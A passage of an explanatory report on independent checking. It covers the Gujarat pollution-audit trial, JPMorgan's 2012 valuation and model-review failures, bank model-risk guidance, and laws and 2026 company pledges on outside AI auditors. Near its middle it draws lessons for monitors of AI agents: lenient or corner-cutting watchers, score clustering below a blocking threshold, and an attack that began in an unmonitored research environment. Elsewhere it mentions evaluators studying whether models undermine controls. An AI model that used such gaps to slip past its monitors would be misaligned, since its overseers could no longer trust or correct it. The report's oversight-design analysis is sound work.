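| The same excess, air pollutants | 31 points | none |
| Average gap between audit and engineers' reading | −0.30 standard deviations | −0.09 standard deviations |

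Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, Duflo and colleagues conclude that 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new terms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

An average gap of 0.30 standard deviations is large in physical terms. One of the water pollution measures is biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use to break down waste. For plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere, a gap of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30.

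Advance notice of audits probably provides an innocent explanation for only a little of the 29-point gap. Plants could run their filters on the day of an audit, whereas the engineers came unannounced. But plants on the new terms also knew their audit dates, and the excess of compliant readings there was only 5 points. The engineers found no cluster of readings just below the limit, so the auditors' cluster does not mean that plants were carefully keeping their pollution at a legal level.

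Better auditors could not make plants file reports. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants on the new terms filed no audit, much the same as under the old system. Some were exempt or had closed, but others seem to have preferred to risk a penalty. The researchers found signs that, under the old system, the plants that didn't file included especially dirty ones.

### What the plants did about it

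About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at all the plants they could reach. Plants on the new terms polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. The improvement was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

This result is less secure than the one about the auditors because it depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to consider the high readings genuine, since those plants also had records of earlier violations and high readings for other pollutants.

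The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest fifth of the distribution, and GPCB's penalties are a likely reason. When GPCB acted on a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it used its harshest measures, a closure warning or a cut in utilities, less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% for readings above ten times the limit. Plants far over the limit therefore had much more to fear from an honest audit than plants slightly over it.

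Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on equipment, and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They caution that these estimates depend on strong assumptions. They also measured the effects over only two years, and the engineers who repeated the readings might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

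### Which parts of the package mattered

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. If auditors get a higher fee but nobody checks them, they can keep the money and still invent readings. Re-checks have less effect if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. And an auditor the plant can't dismiss will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

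In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants on the new terms than at their plants on the old terms. The improvement therefore did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme. Nor did extra income make firms more careful in general, because the same firm would then have improved at all its plants.

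Paying auditors for accuracy probably had a separate effect on what they reported. Reported pollution at plants on the new terms had been falling during 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the accuracy payments began. Plants under the old system showed no similar jump. But the researchers also drew auditors again that year, and more firms took part, so the payments were not the only change.

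The payments alone can't explain why any auditor did the full work. An auditor who invented all the readings would have saved about 26,000 rupees per audit in travel and laboratory costs and lost at most 17,500 by falling from the top fee to the bottom one. Those who did the full work may have feared losing their place in the scheme or their certificate. Auditors also reported more candidly in the first year, before any pay depended on accuracy.

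The evidence for the re-checks is weaker. After engineers visited an audit firm's client under the old system, the firm became more accurate at similar plants, presumably because it realised that re-checks could happen there too. There is no separate evidence for random assignment or central payment, the two changes that most directly concern independence. The trial therefore supports combining independence with re-checking, but provides little evidence of what independence would achieve alone.

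### More inspections, chosen by lot

Besides reading audits, GPCB sends its own inspectors, and its officials largely decide where they go. The second experiment tested whether this discretion helps or harms. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, explains in its summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, that officials with discretion may follow their own interests instead of the policy, but they can also concentrate scarce inspections on the worst polluters.

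The trial covered 960 plants in three districts, and half of them received extra inspections. Each plant in that half had one guaranteed visit in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. The extra visits were assigned at random and did not depend on what officials suspected about a plant. GPCB could still choose where to carry out its ordinary inspections.

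Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that doubling the inspection rate in this way increased compliance only slightly. In one analysis, the share of readings within the limits rose by about 2.5 percentage points from 59.5%, and average pollution hardly changed. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The evidence suggests that GPCB did not ignore the reports from the extra visits. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group each plant was in. A statistical test in Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) also found no sign that GPCB treated the two groups differently when inspections produced the same findings.

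The researchers attribute the weak effect to poor targeting. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose, and GPCB punishes extreme violators hardest. A visit to a plant slightly over the limit might lead only to a letter, which the plant could ignore with little consequence.

The experiment changed both the number of inspections and how they were chosen, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the value of the officials' judgement. The researchers therefore built a model of how GPCB selects plants and how plants respond, and used the experiment to estimate its key parameters. According to the model, half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those that GPCB expects to be dirtiest may get ten. The visits that officials choose reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

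That ratio comes from simulations and depends on whether the model describes the officials and plants correctly. It also measures pollution reduction, which requires a penalty or a credible threat of one after the visit. The simulation with IRS data produced a similar ratio for tax recovered, but an audit that finds unpaid tax leads to a demand for payment much more directly than a plant visit leads to lower pollution.

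### What the officials knew

Officials don't need to know very much to produce the estimated advantage. Suppose that 10% of plants are extreme polluters and that only these respond to a visit. A hundred random visits would reach 10 of them. If officials know enough to send 30 of every 100 visits to extreme polluters, they achieve three times as much, even though the other 70 visits accomplish nothing.

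Duflo and colleagues find that the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) has poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. In the year before the trial, GPCB took no pollution readings at more than half of the plants. It probably knew much more about plants that had already been in trouble, because each inspection, order and reply went into the plant's file.

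One of these files shows how inspectors built up such knowledge. GPCB inspected a plant in September 2008 and in January 2009 ordered it to close. The plant installed pollution-control equipment about two weeks later. Inspectors returned twice in the following week, and in May GPCB issued a second closure order. The plant then changed its production process, an inspector visited again in June, and GPCB lifted the order. Three of the four inspections were return visits to a plant GPCB already knew was a problem.

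The Dutch student-grant profile used general characteristics that gave almost no indication of whether a particular student was cheating. GPCB could instead use a plant's own history, since pollution tends to persist until the plant changes its equipment or process.

Choosing which plants to inspect by their history can miss a dirty plant that nobody has visited. The audits under the new terms could help, since they gave GPCB more reliable readings from plants its inspectors might seldom visit. The random inspections were an inefficient way to reduce pollution, but they also provided information that the researchers needed to estimate what the officials' choices achieved.

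The threefold advantage is an average, so it doesn't show that officials were impartial. An official could spare a few well-connected polluters, inspect the other dirty plants, and still do better than random selection overall. Choosing some inspections at random would give each of the spared plants some risk of a visit that no official could prevent.

Other research also finds value in targeting, though it measures different things. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* studied randomly assigned workplace-safety inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which reduced serious injuries and illnesses by 9% over five years. The researchers then used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most harm. They estimated that with this targeting, OSHA could avert 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspects without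 spending more.

That analysis ranked workplaces by how much an inspection would improve them. This ranking can differ from one based on danger alone, because a very dangerous workplace may change little after an inspection. Similarly, a plant in Gujarat that is slightly over the limit may add to the pollution but have little reason to respond to inspectors.

Kang and Silveira studied a separate form of discretion, officials' freedom to adjust penalties. They found that removing it would raise enforcement costs and reduce compliance among dischargers whose violations do the most social harm. A regulator that uses fixed rules to choose sites therefore does not necessarily also need fixed penalties.

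### From the trial to national rules

3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the audit trial, reported that GPCB was changing its regulations in response to the trial to make audits independent. India's environment ministry introduced the national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the rules provide for random assignment of auditors, as in the Gujarat trial, and that audits will supplement government monitoring without replacing it.

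Registered auditors will collect and analyse samples, assess pollution-control equipment and report violations, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. A new agency will oversee their certification and performance. If that oversight includes unannounced repeat readings, the scheme will share another feature with the Gujarat package.

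How auditors will be paid is less clear. According to *Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an unsigned summary from Corporate Affairs Bulletin, the government will set the fees, the payment process and the method of random assignment in later guidelines. Auditors must sign a conflict-of-interest declaration. The old Gujarat system had formal safeguards too, but false reports were common because plants hired and paid their own auditors and hardly anyone checked the work.

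Experts quoted in Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) warn that the scheme depends on the auditors' independence and that pollution boards have limited capacity to penalise offenders. The Gujarat results support both concerns. Honest reports there seem to have reduced pollution mainly at plants that faced a serious risk of punishment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* adds that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

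### Which lessons apply to AI watchers

Neither trial involved AI, so any lesson for watchers is an inference. The case against letting the checked party appoint its checker applies well to AI, because it doesn't depend on the watcher having motives. Suppose a team tries five watchers on its agent and keeps the one that interrupts least. That watcher may be the most accurate, or it may be the one that misses the most failures. If many teams choose this way, sellers have a reason to make their watchers lenient, much as lenient auditors attracted clients in Gujarat.

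An outside body could instead assign evaluators at random from a list of qualified candidates. Frequent changes would add a lot of work where each new evaluator needs months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors, who also need time to learn a client's books.

Payment matters for the companies that sell or run watchers, since the models themselves aren't paid. If fees came from a central pool, a seller would no longer depend on the customer whose agents it checks. The fee must also cover the cost of the work, for software as well as for human auditors. Apollo Research estimated that three strong models can grade a session for up to 89 cents. A supplier that offers the same service for 5 cents should have to explain how, because it may be skipping most of the session, just as cheap auditors in Gujarat probably skipped measurements.

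Checking the auditors is the easiest part of the Gujarat approach to copy, because independent reviewers can recheck a random share of a monitor's verdicts. The engineers in Gujarat took new samples rather than just rereading the auditor's report. Similarly, reviewers checking a software agent's work would examine the database or the payment itself instead of the log.

The trial also suggests an easy way to decide what to check first. Apollo's default setting blocks actions that score 6 or higher for severity. If a watcher gave unusually many actions a 5, reviewers could re-check those before the rest. The cluster alone would prove little, since a model may use some numbers more than others. The researchers in Gujarat needed the engineers' readings to rule out innocent explanations.

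The effect of re-checks on behaviour depends on human motives. Auditors became more truthful partly because they expected to lose money or work if the engineers caught them. A deployed watcher doesn't become more careful when someone re-checks it. Its developers, who can respond to a bonus or the loss of a contract, have to correct it. They could also train it to agree with the re-checks, but it would then learn the reviewers' mistakes as well as their correct judgements.

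Plants cleaned up because their managers feared closure. More truthful reports about an AI agent will likewise reduce harm only if someone acts on them, which OpenAI's responders did not do after the June alert.

Discretion is also valuable where reviewers of AI agents have similar knowledge. People who have handled an agent's earlier failures may know which tasks and teams cause trouble, and they should be free to pick some of the cases for review. GPCB's files remained useful because a dirty plant usually stays dirty until someone rebuilds part of it, but a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the new model may fail at different tasks. After such a change, reviewers should rely less on the old record and pick more cases at random until they have a new one.

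## JPMorgan Chase in 2012 and independent model review in banks

The auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants that hired and paid them. A bank's internal checkers are employees, so their independence depends on who manages them, who sets their pay and who has to listen when they object. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The staff who checked the traders' prices worked in the traders' unit and accepted prices that made the trades look better than they were. A separate group that reviewed the unit's new risk model did little better.

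Most of the evidence comes from two investigations published in 2013: *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and a report by a task force of the bank's own managers. The task force was also not fully independent. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called its report an inside job and pointed out that its views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched what Dimon had already concluded about himself. The task force's findings about lower-level failures are more credible, since they embarrassed the bank and the Senate investigators largely agreed with them.

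### The price checkers

The losses arose in the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. The net size of its London credit derivatives portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

Many of these contracts traded too rarely to have a single market price. Dealers quoted a price at which they would buy and a higher one at which they would sell, and the CIO's traders normally valued their positions near the midpoint. In January 2012, as losses grew, the traders began to choose values closer to whichever end of the range made the losses look smaller.

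The CIO's Valuation Control Group was supposed to test those values against outside prices at the end of each month. In effect, one employee did this for the whole portfolio. The group belonged to the CIO's finance staff, whose head reported primarily to the head of the CIO and only secondarily to the bank's chief financial officer.

The group accepted a trader's value if it fell within the range of quoted prices, plus a tolerance. At the end of March the traders' values were $512 million more favourable than the midpoints of those ranges, but the group's test required a correction of only about $17 million. The $512 million was about 0.3% of the portfolio's net size, so each value could look reasonable on its own.

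Checking which side of the midpoint the values fell on would have revealed more. If traders are equally likely to choose a value on either side, the chance that at least 18 of 20 values make the portfolio look better is about 1 in 5,000. The accuracy score in the Gujarat trial used the same idea. One overworked employee could have run such a test in an afternoon, but would have had to tell the unit's own managers that its losses were half a billion dollars larger than reported.

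On 10 May 2012 JPMorgan Chase disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter. In the quarterly report filed that day, management also concluded that the bank's disclosure controls were effective, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. In July the bank cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million because it no longer trusted the traders' valuations. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), published the same day, the bank conceded that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio.

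### A model that halved the measured risk

The bank also limited how much risk the CIO could take. One of its main measures was value at risk (VaR), here an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5% of days. In January 2012 the CIO's VaR rose above its limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Senior managers, including Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit. They had heard that a new CIO model was nearly ready and would reduce the CIO's VaR.

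| CIO value at risk, late January 2012 | Amount | Compared with the $95 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $132 million | 39% above |
| New model | $66 million | 31% below |

The CIO's traders could now add to their positions without breaching this limit. The person who built the new model worked for the CIO's trading side and had not built a VaR model before. The model ran on spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data into them by hand.

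The bank's Model Review Group, which was not part of the CIO, approved the model at the end of January. The group required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with the losses that followed. The task force found that the CIO had pressed for quick approval, and that this pressure may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook operational flaws.

The task force later found an error in one of the spreadsheets. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum:

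$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{(r_0+r_1)/2}\quad\text{became}\quad\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_0+r_1}$$

The sum is twice the average, so the measured movement was half the true one. The task force could not establish when the error entered the calculation, so the error may not explain the drop in January.

Back-testing can expose a fault of this size quickly. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses exceed a correct 95% VaR on 5% of days and exceed half that figure on about 21%. Over 60 trading days, a model that reports half the correct VaR would therefore have losses above its VaR on about 12 days instead of 3. The bank went back to the old model in May and raised the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

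### More than 330 breaches

The portfolio also had limits on risk measures other than VaR. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches across five risk measures in the first four months of 2012. Managers raised some limits, let other breaches continue and questioned the measures. One simple measure, how much the portfolio would lose from a small change in credit prices, exceeded its limit by more than 1,000% by mid-April, and CIO staff argued that it was out of date.

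Another calculation, made in February for the bank's capital requirements, estimated a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year. The CIO's senior market risk officer dismissed the figure as "garbage". It was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, since it was an estimate of an extreme outcome and not a forecast. But it was many times larger than earlier results, and that was enough reason for someone outside the CIO to investigate it.

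These breaches make it doubtful that accurate prices or a correct VaR alone would have prevented the loss. The managers had a warning and decided it did not require them to stop, as OpenAI's responders did after the June alert. With accurate prices, the bank's leaders would at least have seen the size of the losses earlier, when the portfolio was smaller.

### Effective challenge

US regulators had already published guidance on most of these failures. The Federal Reserve wrote *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It came out in April 2011, almost ten months before the CIO's new model was approved.

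Under the 2011 guidance, the people who validate a model should generally not be responsible for developing or using it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Validation covers the model's inputs and reports as well as its calculations. Its three core parts are an assessment of the model's design, monitoring while the model is in use, and a comparison of its estimates with actual outcomes. Banks were also expected to review each model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve considered validation especially useful in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic and recent data may not include periods of stress.

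The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on the reviewer's incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has a better incentive to object when the model's builders have no say over the reviewer's pay or promotion. The reviewer must also know enough to recognise a fault, and have the formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers to get it fixed.

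The CIO's price checkers were weak on all three. They worked for the unit whose results they could damage, one employee could not examine a large and complicated portfolio in depth, and their superiors had little reason to back them against the traders. The Model Review Group had better incentives because it was outside the CIO, but it seems to have lacked either the expertise or the authority to insist on a proper test. Moving the price checkers to another department would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

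The guidance described a good review, but it could not ensure that banks had the staff to do one or that busy managers waited for the results. In January 2013 the Federal Reserve and the OCC took enforcement action against JPMorgan Chase through consent orders, which are binding agreements to correct failings. The bank said that many of the required actions matched its own task force's recommendations and that it had already carried out some of them.

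### Knowledge and distance

A separate review unit may not know enough to challenge specialists. Traders who deal in a contract every day know which quotes are stale and which dealers are serious, and the person who built a model knows where its data are sparse. An outside reviewer may ask naive questions, delay sound models and miss the real fault. Reviewers who depend on the specialists to explain everything can also come to accept their assumptions.

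A checker has to both notice an error and press the point, so the chance of a correction is roughly

$$P(\text{corrected}) = P(\text{notices}) \times P(\text{presses the point} \mid \text{notices})$$

Banks try to give independent reviewers access to specialists' knowledge instead of choosing between independence and expertise. An invented example shows why. Suppose a specialist inside the unit notices 80% of serious errors but pushes to correct only 30% of those, while a distant reviewer notices 40% and pushes to correct 90% of those. The specialist gets 24% of serious errors corrected and the reviewer gets 36%. If the reviewer could learn enough from insiders to notice 70%, the reviewer's figure would rise to 63%.

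In its 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve accepted that developers and users may be the best people to do some validation work, provided that an independent party reviews it critically and carries out further checks. These checks matter because a developer who selects all the tests can leave out those the model might fail. Similarly, an AI agent's developers could run the standard tests, and a reviewer could then add their own cases.

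Another solution is to borrow specialists from a different unit. JPMorgan's investment bank also traded credit derivatives and valued them at the midpoint. Its staff understood the products but were not responsible for the CIO's results. In May 2012 the bank's deputy chief risk officer told the CIO to value its positions at the midpoint too, so its traders could no longer choose flattering prices. Comparing the two units' prices in February would have required no new expertise.

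Many banks also place risk officers beside the traders but have the central risk department decide their pay and promotion. The officers hear about new trades early, and they report primarily to the central department and only secondarily to the business. This arrangement can still fail if an officer hopes to move to the trading desk later or gets used to its way of thinking. After the loss, JPMorgan set up a forum of senior finance and risk executives to oversee valuations. The bank-wide head of valuation control chaired it under the direction of the chief financial officer.

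Internal auditors provide a further check by assessing whether the review process works, without repeating every validation. At the CIO, they could have asked how many people tested the portfolio's prices and how often those people overruled a trader.

### The 2026 revision

In April 2026 the US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but puts less weight on having a separate unit do the review.

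| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, and standing and influence |
| Who validates | Generally staff who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in the result | Not specified |
| How often | Review at least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

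The 2026 guidance states that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The earlier version, OCC (2011), listed "an appropriate incentive and organizational structure" among a bank's controls. The Model Review Group's failure partly supports the new wording, because that group was separate from the CIO and still did a poor review. But the Valuation Control Group shows how structure affects rigour, because a checker who answers to the traders' managers is less likely to examine the traders' prices closely. The 2026 guidance does acknowledge conflicts of interest between reporting lines, including between development and validation groups.

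The revision also allows a bank to use a model before validating it for reasons such as an urgent business need. The Federal Reserve suggests that the bank then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell those concerned, and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The CIO considered its own new model urgent, so someone outside the business unit needs to decide what counts as urgent.

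The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The version that the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, adopted in 2017 covered many smaller banks, because it generally exempted only those with less than $1 billion (FDIC, 2024). Regulators will no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

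The revision excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers other AI models. If a bank uses a statistical model to score loan applications and an agent built on a language model to read the documents and decide, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. It also excludes simple fixed rules, and much of a watcher that combines such rules with a language model would therefore fall outside it.

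Banks still have to control these systems. The Federal Reserve expects them to use their existing risk management to determine the right controls for tools that the guidance does not cover. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that this leaves bankers to work out the risks of agents for themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the revision, said that the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

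## Laws and pledges on outside auditors

A bank's model reviewers work for the bank, even if they are independent of its traders. Several laws on algorithms require a check by someone outside the company, and in September 2026 the leading US AI developers voluntarily promised outside checks. In most of these schemes, the company under review still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the trial changed who paid.

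### Four laws and their tests of independence

The audit rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, an outside auditor must assess whether the company complies with the Act and give a clear opinion, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

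Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, defines auditor independence. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the year after. It also must not have audited the platform for "longer than 10 consecutive years", and must not charge "fees which are contingent on the result of the audit".

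The limit on other services addresses a concern that the Counter Extremism Project raised in *Proposed Digital Services Act* (2021), its response to the draft law. The concern was that auditors might approve a platform to protect their consulting contracts with it. Because the audits are annual, the limit in effect lasts as long as the auditor keeps the client, plus the year before and the year after.

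The ban on result-dependent fees covers this year's audit but not the hope of being hired for the next one. An adverse opinion costs the auditor, on average,

$$\text{rise in the chance of dismissal} \times \text{value of the future work}$$

Suppose an auditor would earn €1 million a year in profit from a platform for another five years, and an adverse opinion makes dismissal 30 percentage points more likely. Giving that opinion would cost the auditor an expected €1.5 million, even though no fee depends on the result. The ten-year cap limits this loss only loosely. The old system in Gujarat had a three-year cap, and false reports were still common.

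The platform also checks whether its own auditor is independent, following the European Commission's steps. But once appointed, the auditor has considerable freedom. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) leaves the choice of samples to the auditor, who could, for example, draw content-removal decisions at random. If the opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to say what it will change or justify changing nothing. This gives the auditor some of the influence that effective challenge requires in banks.

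New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The city's rules require an auditor "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". They exclude anyone who has been involved in developing, distributing or using the tool, and anyone who works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either. But the employer or the vendor can choose and pay the auditor.

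The rules also specify the auditor's main calculation, the impact ratio. It resembles the ratio that PwC used for the student-grant checks, but compares each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum acceptable ratio. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group, even if the people it picked were unsuitable. Because the audit compares totals, it can reveal a pattern of unequal treatment but can't show whether the tool was right to reject a particular applicant.

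Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, follow generally accepted auditing standards, and assess both compliance and the company's internal controls. California and New York have similar safety laws, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

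The auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor also has a right to the material it reasonably needs. The central question is whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

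Much of the Act concerns the safety framework that each developer must write and follow. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects a framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. The developer decides how strict its promises on these subjects are, so an auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework. The Act also requires an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns, which could reveal problems that an auditor didn't know to look for.

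The EU's AI Act relies much more on self-assessment. For most of the uses it lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider itself checks that the system meets the rules, so a hiring tool that needs an outside auditor in New York doesn't need one under the Act. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, must have an outside assessment if the provider has not fully applied recognised technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices is subject to the rules for those products, which often require an outside assessment too.

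The outside assessors are "notified bodies", organisations that a national authority has approved for the task. Each must be independent of the provider, but the provider "may choose any of the notified bodies" and pays for the work. A public authority instead assesses biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review.

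| | DSA, Article 37 | Local Law 144 | Illinois SB 315 | AI Act, outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The platform | The employer or vendor | The developer | The provider, with a few exceptions |
| Who receives the findings? | The platform and regulators; the public gets an edited version | The employer, which posts a summary | The developer; the Act also has publication rules | The provider, which needs a certificate |
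| Who controls the rules and records? | The Commission sets the audit rules; the platform holds the data | The city fixes the calculation; the employer or vendor usually supplies the data | The developer writes the framework and holds the records | The Act and technical standards set the rules; the provider writes the documentation |
| May the auditor choose which decisions to examine? | Yes, through its samples | No, it compares totals | Partly; it can request material, but its subject is the company's compliance | Partly; it can run its own tests, mainly before launch |

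None of these tests addresses the fourth question about independence, whether the checker shares faults with what it checks. They concern money and past involvement, so an auditor could pass all of them and still use the developer's own model to read the developer's logs, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

### What a second look found in New York

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces Local Law 144. The comptroller is an elected state official whom the agency neither appoints nor pays. The agency had found one possible violation, but his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for compliance staff.

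If all 17 instances were real violations, the agency had caught about 6% of them. The figures are better evidence of how well the agency checked than of how many employers complied. The instances are only potential violations, and one company may account for several, so the figures don't show that half of the companies broke the law.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found the agency's enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the main problems: the agency handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records, made few checks on its own initiative, and poorly reviewed the bias audits that employers had posted.

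The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, or it may be breaking the law. Complaints don't reliably show which, because applicants often don't know that software screened them. The agency would have to ask employers what they use, and it could choose some at random.

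No definition of an independent auditor can prevent this failure. Some plants in Gujarat also filed no audit, even under the new terms. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, so repeating his review in a year or two would be a good way to test whether enforcement has improved.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon promised evaluators "employee-like access" there too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes what such access should allow embedded evaluators to do: observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk directly to employees.

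That could remedy a weakness of ordinary outside testing, which gives an evaluator brief access to a finished model. The July attack began in a research environment that OpenAI's behavioural monitoring didn't cover. An evaluator who tested only the released model would have had no reason to ask about that environment, but one who worked in the building might have had a reason.

The pledges left the terms open. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited unnamed sources as saying that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions,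 but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is reasonable for a flaw that others could exploit, and security researchers commonly agree to one. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a company ignored an alert.

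On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore keep its promise with a narrow review by a firm of its choice.

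### What the companies had done by December

On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

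| Company and evaluator | Work | Known limits and conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Faculty | Tests of models and their safeguards | Anthropic pays, and Accenture has other business with it |
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Anthropic chose the evaluator |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models undermine controls | OpenAI selects the staff they may interview and can withhold information |
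| OpenAI and METR | Assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

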